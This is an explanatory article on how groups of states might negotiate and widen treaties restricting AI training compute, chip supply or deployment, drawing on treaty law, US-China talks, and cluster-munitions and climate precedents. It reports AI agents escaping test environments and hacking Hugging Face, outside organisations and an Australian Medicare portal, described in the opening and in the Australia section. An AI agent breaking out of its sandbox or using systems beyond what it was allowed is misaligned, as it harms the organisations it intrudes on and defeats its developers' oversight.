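# How groups of states build and widen a treaty restricting AI compute or deployment

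## What is being restricted, and how a treaty comes into being

An international restriction on artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement among states to limit the computing power that developers may use to build AI systems, or what developers and users may do with the finished systems. States have made comparable agreements about landmines, nuclear weapons and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Work on such an agreement for AI is at an early stage. Governments have signed joint statements and held summits, but in November 2026 they could not agree to open treaty talks even on the narrower matter of weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

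Diplomats at the United Nations have discussed AI since 2013, at first mainly in terms of human rights and weapons. Broader safety questions were harder to discuss. Renata Dwan, a UN Foundation fellow who helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that some developing countries had asked whether talk of safety was a way to keep the technology from them. She thinks a consensus on managing AI risks is only now forming.

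Governments took the matter up seriously in 2026 because AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of tests and entered real computer systems. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software for other developers. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked outside organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In September, leaders of 20 countries and of the European Commission cited such incidents in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. At the UN General Assembly that month, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*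 (2026), though that count covers all kinds of concerns about AI.

### Frontier AI, compute and FLOP

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Haydn Belfield, 2024) defines it more narrowly, as models that use more computing power in training than any before them and that may endanger national security. Compute means the computing power needed to train or run a model, and also the chips that supply it.

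The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of operations it uses. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP (a 2 followed by 21 zeros) and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, 10,000 times as much. He thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. The data centre for such a run would need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, roughly the demand of a city of a million people.

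During training, a developer feeds a model enormous amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well, which takes months for the largest models. Deployment is the use of the trained model by the public, paying businesses or the developer's own staff. Developers test a model between training and deployment, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during this testing. A rule that applies only to public release would not cover a developer's own tests.

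Regulators often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, which makes it hard to restrict dangerous abilities directly. A developer can estimate in advance how much computation training will take, measured in FLOP, so governments use that number as a stand-in for risk. Compute is also hard to hide. Belfield pointed out that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He granted that the case for restricting compute weakens if better algorithms let developers do more with less of it, or if developers learn to spread a training run over many sites.

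### What each kind of restriction would forbid

The simplest compute restriction is a cap on training runs. When Belfield wrote, 10²⁶ FLOP had become the usual threshold above which governments gave a model extra scrutiny. Under a treaty that capped runs at that threshold, GPT-4 would have been lawful because it used a fifth of that amount, but a developer planning a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to shrink or abandon it. Belfield described a milder rule that would require a regulator to approve each very large run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

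Limits on chips take effect earlier, since a developer without the chips cannot attempt the run. The United States imposes such limits on China by national law. The most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can obtain is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, and they need a licence for it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to data centres abroad where Chinese firms rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Washington can loosen these export controls on its own whenever it likes. Belfield proposes a treaty version, the Secure Chips Agreement, which borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified its domestic regulation of frontier AI.

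Deployment restrictions apply after a model has been trained. Some ban particular uses. The European Union's AI Act prohibits social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or personal traits, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, as Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* reports. An employer in the Union therefore may not use software to recognise its staff's emotions, however small the model.

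Another form of restriction is a compulsory test before release, which Belfield calls release gate regulation. Independent evaluators examine a high-risk model, and the regulator decides whether the company may put it on the market. If the results do not show that the model is acceptably safe, the company must run more tests, add safeguards or retrain it. Legislators can also add controls at earlier stages. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarised an outline for US legislation that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published on 30 November 2026. The plan would let the government block models it judged unsafe, and would also require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally.

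### From declaration to binding law

Treaty campaigns often start with a political declaration, a joint statement of aims that creates no legal duty. The Paris Call for AI safety and security, a French initiative of November 2026, is one example. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the companies that signed it promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of trouble and shut down systems that go wrong. Nobody can compel them to keep the promise. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law scholar at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the contents but that such pledges fail without regulators to follow them up.

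A negotiating mandate is a formal decision to start negotiating a treaty. States can discuss a subject for years without one. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons began in 2014, under a convention on particularly inhumane arms. In November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties start negotiating rules. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, and campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the weak wording, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

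States have made even less progress toward a treaty on general AI safety. Two days after the Geneva meeting ended, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, by asking states to begin discussions on a common framework for managing AI risks, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported. He wanted the framework within a year. The organisers did not aim to adopt a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

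Once states have a mandate, their delegates negotiate a draft, sometimes starting from a text that outside experts wrote in advance. Negotiations end with adoption, which does not by itself bind any state to the treaty. DIRCO's *Terminology relating to treaties*, a glossary from South Africa's foreign ministry, defines adoption as the formal act by which the negotiating parties settle the treaty's form and content, for instance by a vote.

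States then sign the treaty. A few treaties take effect on signature alone, but if a treaty requires ratification, signing does not commit a state to its terms. A signatory must still refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. A state that signed a cap on training and then helped a developer rush through a very large training run before ratifying might well breach this duty, though the state could dispute that.

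Ratification is the act by which a state that has signed a treaty agrees to be bound by it. Some states use acceptance or approval instead, usually because their constitutions do not require the head of state to ratify. According to the World Intellectual Property Organization's *Treaty Terminology Glossary*, this has the same legal effect. Either step is slow because it can require a vote in parliament, agreement among ministries and new domestic law. Governments may also have little reason to hurry. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article published by Portfolio, draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh to explain that a government gains in reputation as soon as it signs, while the burdens come later.

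A treaty enters into force when it starts to bind the states that have ratified it. Its text sets the condition for this, normally a minimum number of ratifications. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 but, according to Portfolio, was still the only one to have done so in September, so the convention was not yet in force.

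A treaty binds a state when the state has consented to it and the treaty has entered into force. In September 2026, the AI convention had not entered into force, and Albania had not consented to it. The European Union had consented, but its only obligation under the convention was still the signatory's duty of good faith.

A treaty can take many years to enter into force after it opens for signature. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the rules for treaties themselves, was adopted on 22 May 1969 and opened for signature the next day. It entered into force on 27 January 1980, more than ten years later. Training compute grew about 10,000-fold in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, so a FLOP figure that negotiators write into a treaty could be badly out of date before it binds anyone.

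A state that missed the signing can join later by accession, which, according to DIRCO, has the same legal effect as ratification. An established treaty can gain most of its new parties this way. Under the Vienna Convention, a party may withdraw on the terms the treaty lays down, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. The length of notice matters for a cap on training because a frontier run takes only months.

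### The states and advocates

A frontier state is one whose territory hosts leading AI developers, currently chiefly the United States and China. An affected state suffers, or expects to suffer, serious harm from a technology, whether or not it produces that technology. Barbados is an example. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reported that Prime Minister Mia Mottley argued at the Bridgetown summit that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to switch off any system it buys.

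Middle powers have diplomatic or economic weight, but none can match the United States or China on its own. Canada, for example, signed the Paris Call, and its government has announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. It therefore has an interest in rules for other countries' AI industries, and some industry of its own to protect.

Norm entrepreneurs are people, organisations or governments that try to persuade others to accept a new standard of conduct. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots has this role in the Geneva weapons talks. For frontier AI, the campaigner Andrea Miotti urged governments to outlaw superintelligence without waiting for another warning, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all mental work.

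A holdout is a state that stays outside a treaty even though its conduct matters to the treaty's aim. No treaty on frontier training exists yet, but the United States seems the most likely holdout. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that President Trump has declared that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### No cap on frontier training so far

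As of 1 December 2026, no known treaty caps the training of frontier AI. The Council of Europe's convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no ceiling on compute. The US treasury secretary said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found that no written statement from their talks included the agreement. Within the United States, firm limits are still proposals. Amodei's outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, but as a national law it would leave developers in other countries free to continue.

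## Choosing a restriction and working out which states it needs

A ban on social scoring protects people in every state that enforces it, whatever other states do. But if every state except the United States and China capped training runs, most of the largest would still go ahead as planned. A government that wants a treaty therefore has to decide what the treaty will restrict before it can know which states need to sign.

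### Four restrictions compared

The table sets out four things that a treaty could restrict. It assumes that member states enforce their own rules.

| What the treaty restricts | States that must join | What a partial coalition achieves | How a holdout defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs, through a cap on compute | Every state whose developers could exceed the cap, at present chiefly the United States and China | A delay, until the best developer outside the coalition catches up | It lets its own developers exceed the cap, or attracts developers from member states |
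| Chip supply | The states whose companies carry out steps in chipmaking that nobody else can | Scarcer and more expensive chips for outsiders, if members control at least one such step | It builds its own chip industry, resells chips, or rents out computing power |
| Specified uses of AI | No particular state | Protection for people in the member states | It keeps the use going on its own territory, and its companies may reach members' residents online |
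| Access to members' markets | Enough states that developers would rather meet the conditions than lose the customers | Little at first, then possibly safer products everywhere | It offers developers a large market without conditions, or retaliates against members |

A lower cap on training compute leaves a wider safety margin, but more governments have to agree to it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed forbidding training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the usual regulatory threshold of 10²⁶. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so both would have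 been illegal. Many more companies can afford a run of that size than one of 10²⁶, and they are spread over more countries.

Chip control needs a different set of states, some of which have no leading AI developer. Taiwan and the Netherlands matter far more to a restriction on chips than to a cap on training, because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. States that host data centres also matter, because a Chinese firm can rent chips there that it is not allowed to buy.

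### How one state's restraint affects the rest

In a hypothetical world of five states, A to E, all the AI developers are in A. The other four states have many AI customers but would need years to build their own AI industry.

In the simplest case, each state that adopts the restriction reduces the total harm. Suppose employers in each of five states, A to E, run 100 harmful AI systems, such as software that rates workers' emotions, for a total of 500. If B bans these systems, 400 remain. If C, D and E follow, 100 remain, all of them in A. It hardly matters which state goes first, and A's refusal does not reduce what the others have gained. Poor enforcement shrinks the benefit but does not remove it. If developers in A keep selling online and each member stops only 80 of its 100 systems, the four members still reduce the total from 500 to 180.

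This arithmetic only works for harm that stays where people use the system. If a company in state A runs an AI agent that breaks into a bank in state B, B cannot prevent the break-in by banning such agents within its own borders.

Preventing superintelligence follows what economists call a weakest-link pattern, in which the least restrained actor decides the outcome for everyone. Suppose that developers in A would build superintelligence in year 5. B could create its own industry and get there in year 7, C in year 9, and D and E in year 15. The date that matters is the earliest one among the states outside the treaty:

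| Members of the treaty | First superintelligence |
|---|---|
| B, C, D and E | Year 5, as without a treaty |
| A | Year 7 |
| A and B | Year 9 |
| A, B and C | Year 15 |
| All five | None while the treaty holds |

A joining alone would gain everyone two years, but the other four states could all join without A and change nothing. The example assumes that a halt in A doesn't affect the others' speed. In practice, followers often copy the leader, so they might slow down once A had nothing new to copy. They would speed up if A's engineers moved to B.

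A partial cap is worth more to a government that fears accidents than to one that thinks any superintelligence would be fatal. If two developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is 19%. Stopping one developer lowers that chance to 10%, which is a large reduction. But if the first superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, stopping one developer only delays that outcome.

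In the last pattern, the states gain nothing until enough of them join. Suppose B requires developers to pass safety tests before they sell there. Meeting this requirement would cost A's developers $25 million a year, and they earn $10 million a year in each of the four foreign markets. If B acts alone, the developers leave, since they would rather lose $10 million than spend $25 million. If C joins, they would lose $20 million by leaving both markets, which is still less than the cost of complying, so they leave. B and C then lose the products without getting the tests they wanted. If D joins too, the loss rises to $30 million and the developers meet the requirement. E also gets the safer models, even though it didn't join.

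If the developers can sell a tested version in B, C and D and an untested one elsewhere, the members would protect only their own residents, and each state's restraint would again add its own share to the total protection. A's government could also threaten tariffs, which would make membership more expensive and might deter the third state that the coalition needs.

Chip controls also have little effect until enough supplier states join. If B and C are the only states that make an essential machine, B achieves little by refusing to sell it to A while C keeps selling. Once both refuse, A has to do without the machine until it can build its own.

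### Where the developers and the chips are

In the real world, the United States and China are both in A's position. Scher and colleagues described them as the centres of most frontier AI development. Using late-2025 figures from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, they estimated that the nearest Chinese developer was about six months behind the American frontier. If the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They added that nobody knows how far the frontier is from superintelligence.

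For a cap on training, these lags are more useful than a count of companies by country because they show how much delay each set of members would achieve. But they are rough and a year old, and a strong new model from a third country would shorten the second lag.

Estimates of the chip gap are less reliable because the people who make them often have a policy to defend. US Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and related technology, and that it had ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. He was defending US export controls, and the low number of orders could also mean that Chinese firms already have acceptable substitutes. Trump said the same day that China makes chips too and would make its own if the United States stopped selling to it, according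 to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Counting a country's AI chips would be hard. Scher and colleagues expect that governments would first have to find the chips through company reports, supply records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Even an accurate count could mislead negotiators, since a chip may be owned by an American company, located in a third country and used by a Chinese developer. That third country would have to join any treaty that relied on inspecting data centres. Trump said in November that he would not let US companies build data centres abroad. If he does this, more of the world's compute will be in the United States, and a treaty that the United States doesn't join will cover less of it.

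### The case for starting with the United States and China

In the plan from Scher and colleagues at MIRI, the two frontier states, the United States and China, lead by forming the first executive council of a coalition that nearly every other state is expected to join. The two would offer other governments security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could impose economic sanctions on those that refused. The weakest-link arithmetic supports starting with these two states, because only the states that host the leading developers can postpone the first date, and once they have done so they have a strong interest in stopping everyone else.

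MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that the two governments could cooperate even though they distrust each other and each wants to win, because rivals have become allies before when they faced a common enemy. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan, and Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union against Germany. States will also spend heavily when the threat is serious enough. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual GDP, and MIRI expects a halt to AI development to cost far less.

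MIRI prefers this comparison to the more common comparison to nuclear non-proliferation. Under a non-proliferation treaty, the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and try to stop others from getting them. MIRI's agreement would forbid everyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. It would also be temporary, like a wartime alliance, and members would use the time to make superintelligence safe enough to build.

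The examples are weaker evidence than they look because the alliance formed in all of them. They show little about how often rivals fail to unite. The Second World War also includes a failed attempt. In August 1939, Britain and France were negotiating with the Soviet Union for an alliance against Germany, but the Soviets signed a pact with Germany and took part of Poland. They joined the British side only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, states cannot wait for an attack before uniting.

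Superintelligence also tempts governments, as an invading army usually does not, because each may hope to own it. MIRI grants that some powerful actors will want it whatever the risk, and that the threat is not external in the way a hostile state is. It finds it plausible that either the US or Chinese government would be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other would have serious doubts about going ahead. Neither government has said anything of the kind. VOA reported that Trump called the technology "almost completely good" during his November visit to China, though he added that it needed watching.

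### What the US–China dialogue has produced

MIRI expected the threat to become clearer with time, and the break-ins of 2026 have at least made the American and Chinese governments talk. They held their first dialogue on AI in the United States in September, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. That month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to continue the talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical accounts from the White House and the Chinese State Council, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the State Council writes "AI". According to both accounts, the two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

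If an American company's agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, such a channel could let Beijing learn that it was not under attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. He said the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, expected the November round of talks to take up these questions, along with shared definitions of major risk and a larger role for other countries.

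Progress since September has been slow. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters the same day that officials had talked at a technical level and had nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). Six days later the United States tightened its chip rules, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

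Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent then announced the understanding that humans must take part in military decisions. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out. The two governments would still have to decide, for example, which operations count as major.

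Trump, who had been reluctant in September to add any new guardrails, said on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ found no details of what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The governments set 27 November for the next round of the dialogue, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

By the end of the Shenzhen summit, the dialogue had produced a planned incident channel and some spoken commitments, but no announced limit on training. Analysts do not expect one soon. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the September results might already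 be close to the most the relationship would allow. According to VOA, he thinks China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to keep racing.

A hotline can still be a first step. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on theirs in June 1963, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test. But they had come close to nuclear war over Cuba the previous October and had been negotiating about tests for years. The United States and China have only begun to talk about AI and have not yet announced that they are discussing a cap.

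### The case for starting with middle powers

Other advocates do not want to wait for Washington and Beijing. They argue that a middle power can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop one alone. If it does nothing, it may have to align itself with the likely winner and hope for good treatment. A group of middle powers could instead agree on a treaty now, restrict trade in chips and AI services with states outside it, and add penalties as those states get closer to superintelligence. Each new member would increase the economic losses from staying out. Eventually, one superpower might join to isolate the other.

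In the five-state example, this is a coalition of B, C, D and E. Its members have no frontier developers to restrain, so their own promises not to build superintelligence leave the date at year 5. But they can withhold things A needs, such as customers or chipmaking machines. The plan's supporters recognize that it therefore depends on the coalition reaching a threshold size. In one version, the treaty takes effect only when its members represent at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, so that the first states to sign do not carry a heavy burden while the coalition is weak.

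Those two percentages are a poor measure of strength for a coalition that relies on controlling chips. India, Brazil, Japan and the larger European economies could meet both without Taiwan or the Netherlands. That coalition would be rich and populous, but A could still get its chips. A coalition that relied on controlling access to its customers would need to know how much frontier developers earn in its markets, which neither percentage measures.

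Economic pressure also has limits. A government that believes superintelligence will make it permanently dominant may accept years of lost trade to get there first. Supporters of the plan admit that even complete economic isolation might fail at that stage, which is why they want to start early. Starting early is hard because governments are least willing to make sacrifices for a coalition while the danger still seems distant.

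The strongest argument for a middle-power start is that it needs nobody's permission. The leaders of twenty countries had already signed the call for control of frontier models in September, before Trump said anything about joint guardrails. Their countries could ban harmful uses immediately and benefit even if no other state joined. They could also pass the laws and train the inspectors that a worldwide cap would need, leaving less to do if the superpowers later agreed to one. Scher and colleagues themselves hold that a halt must extend to all countries, so a deal between Washington and Beijing would need this work anyway.

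Both plans therefore eventually need the frontier states to join if the aim is to prevent superintelligence. MIRI's plan relies on fear of the technology to bring the United States and China together, but there is little sign so far that either government is afraid enough. A middle-power coalition would rely on economic pressure, which could work only if the coalition included the right suppliers or enough customers.

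## Affected countries: strong reasons to join, little control over developers

Many countries have neither an essential chip supplier nor a market large enough to matter to AI developers. Barbados, for example, has fewer than 300,000 people, so a large developer could lose every customer there with little effect on its revenue. Such a country also cannot order a developer in California to stop a training run. It can still help a coalition because its vote in the UN General Assembly counts as much as China's, and it may have evidence of harm that negotiators elsewhere lack. Other governments also find it awkward to dismiss a country harmed by something it did not build.

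Affected states were in much the same position over cluster bombs, which other countries had dropped on them, and over climate change, which other countries had mostly caused. In both cases they got much of what they wanted into an international text, but had much less success changing what the most powerful states did.

### Cluster munitions and the Oslo Process

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called bomblets, over a wide area. *Negotiating the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (Dube, 2009) describes canisters that hold up to 650 bomblets. Many fail to explode on landing and lie in fields for years, where they kill farmers and the children who pick them up. The United States dropped more than 270 million bomblets on Laos during the Vietnam War. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, clearance agencies estimated that a million unexploded bomblets remained there.

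States had been discussing cluster munitions under the same convention on inhumane weapons that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. Its members include the main producers and users of cluster munitions, and they traditionally decide by consensus, so any of them could block a ban. In February 2007 Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, started separate talks, much as Canada had done for landmines a decade earlier. The 46 governments that backed him at the first meeting in Oslo promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008.

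That October, Serbia hosted a conference on what affected states needed from the treaty. In Vienna two months later, 138 states discussed how long a country should have to clear its land. Campaigners, the UN Development Programme and the Red Cross had suggested five years. Laos, which had far more unexploded bombs than it could clear in five years, raised concerns, and so did France. The final treaty allows ten years, with extensions. Laos's concerns don't fully explain the longer deadline, because the negotiators modelled it on the one in the landmine treaty.

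African governments organised as a bloc. At a meeting in Livingstone, Zambia, in the spring of 2008, 39 of them endorsed a declaration calling for a total ban on cluster munitions, to apply as soon as the treaty entered into force. They also chose Zambia to coordinate the African delegations at the final negotiations in Dublin. Egypt rejected the declaration. South Africa, whose arms company Denel could make cluster shells, endorsed it but argued at the same meeting that cluster weapons were legitimate if they worked more than 98% of the time. By December, South Africa's defence minister had announced that the country would destroy its stockpile.

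| Issue | What affected and African states asked for | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | A ban without broad exemptions | A ban that exempts weapons with fewer than ten explosives if they meet four other technical conditions |
| Transition period | None, although Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and others wanted one | None |
| Victims | Strong duties to help survivors | Duties to provide medical care, rehabilitation, and social and economic support |
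| Clearance by past users | Responsibility for the states that had dropped the bombs | Encouragement to help, and only for past users that join |
| Joint operations with states outside the treaty | No loopholes | Members may take part |

The bloc did best on rules that members could carry out themselves and worst on those that involved states outside the treaty. Several members fought alongside the United States and wanted to continue. After the Dublin conference, delegates from Benin and Uganda told Dube that they were unhappy with the provision on joint operations. The clause on past users does nothing for Laos or Lebanon, because neither the United States nor Israel joined.

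African governments' influence on the text is hard to measure, because Norway and the campaigners wanted many of the same things. Norway and Austria also helped pay for a later African meeting in Kampala, where 29 governments announced that they would sign. The number of African governments that joined did matter. In May 2008, 107 governments adopted the treaty in Dublin, and 94 signed it when it opened for signature that December, according to ReliefWeb's *The Oslo Process* (2017). Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions* (2009) counted 96 signatories by the following April, of which 36 are African on Dube's list.

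The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed away from the Dublin negotiations on the cluster munitions treaty, and in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine. The treaty still reduced the danger without them, because every member that gave up its cluster bombs removed part of that danger. The United Kingdom, the third-largest user of the previous decade, withdrew all of its own. A cap on AI training could not reduce the danger in this way without the countries where the main developers are based.

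### How small islands won the 1.5°C goal

The Alliance of Small Island States, formed in 1990, has 39 members that together produce less than 1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Rising seas threaten to make some of these countries uninhabitable. They could not reduce global warming by cutting their own emissions, so they concentrated on the temperature goal that all countries would share.

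At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, the large emitters favoured a limit of 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures. The alliance wanted 1.5°C, and more than 100 countries supported that limit. The islands did not get it, but governments promised to review later whether 2°C was safe enough. The review, which involved dozens of scientists, concluded in 2015 that 2°C of warming was not safe.

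The Marshall Islands' foreign minister, Tony de Brum, then assembled a group of rich and poor countries that wanted a strong agreement in Paris. The group eventually included the European Union and the United States. Climate conferences decide by consensus, which gave small islands some leverage because the hosts needed their agreement too. In arms talks, the same rule had helped the large military powers block a ban on cluster munitions. The Paris Agreement of December 2015 commits its parties to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

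In return, the islands had to accept a clause in the accompanying decision, at the United States' insistence, that the article on climate damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. The agreement also lets each country set its own emissions target, so no government has to make the cuts needed to limit warming to 1.5°C. In February 2026 António Guterres told African leaders that the world will overshoot the limit (Pan-African News Wire, *Guterres Tells AU Summit*, 2026). Pacific leaders still made the limit a central priority at their meeting in September (Reklai, *Pacific leaders put unity, climate action and 1.5C at heart*, 2026).

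The 1.5°C goal still led to a standard that campaigners and some courts use to judge national climate plans. After the Paris Agreement, governments asked scientists what meeting the goal would require, and the answer, net zero carbon dioxide emissions by about 2050, became that standard. For AI, the equivalent would be an agreed limit on risk or capability that affected states could hold frontier states to, even while the frontier states refused a cap on compute.

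### What Vanuatu obtained from the world's highest court

In 2019, law students in Vanuatu proposed taking climate change to the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states and answers legal questions from UN bodies. They persuaded their government, which gathered a small group of states to draft a question for the Court about what countries must do to protect the climate and what follows if they fail. More than 130 states co-sponsored the request, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote in March 2023.

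This route suited a small country because it required no consent from the large emitters. One state can sue another at the Court only if both accept its jurisdiction, but the General Assembly can ask for an advisory opinion by a vote in which no state has a veto.

The Court delivered its unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025. It held that general international law obliges every state to prevent significant harm to the climate, rejecting several large emitters' argument that the climate treaties alone define what states owe one another. A country that leaves the Paris Agreement therefore still has duties. The Court treated 1.5°C as the agreement's main temperature goal. A state that fails to regulate private companies' emissions may itself break the law, and could then have to stop the conduct and pay for the damage.

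The opinion is not binding. The Court named no offender, ordered no cuts and awarded no money. A country that wants compensation still has to find a court with jurisdiction and show a direct enough link between another state's failure and its own losses. Governments can cite the opinion in negotiations and lawsuits, but even Pacific governments do not always do so. Five of the 12 Pacific island countries that spoke at the General Assembly in September 2026 mentioned it, according to Devpolicy Blog's *What the Pacific UNGA speeches tell us about geopolitics and regionalism* (2026).

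### Which countries does frontier AI affect?

Two politicians who took part in the Oslo Process on cluster munitions now want controls on AI. Støre, now Norway's prime minister, promoted the September call for control of frontier models together with Finland's president. Micheál Martin, who gave the closing address in Dublin as Ireland's foreign minister, signed the call as prime minister. In 2007, supporters of a cluster munitions ban could cite Laos as a country the weapons had harmed. It is less clear which countries could be cited in the same way for AI.

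Australia has the best-documented harm so far. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from a government institute, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

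OpenAI had recorded internally by 12 August that its agent had hacked an Australian government health portal. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to a public address for security tips. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office. Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September. The breach may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

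Albanese had signed the call for control two days before that announcement, at about the time his office learned of the breach. Nobody has shown that the breach led him to sign. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes his deputy, Richard Marles, describing the impact as "relatively minor".

Other governments expect economic harm, such as the loss of call-centre contracts to software, but they may also expect gains from AI. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reported that the International Monetary Fund thinks AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years in the right circumstances, and that the World Bank has written of a century's development in a decade. A finance minister who reads these figures may conclude that the danger is getting too little AI.

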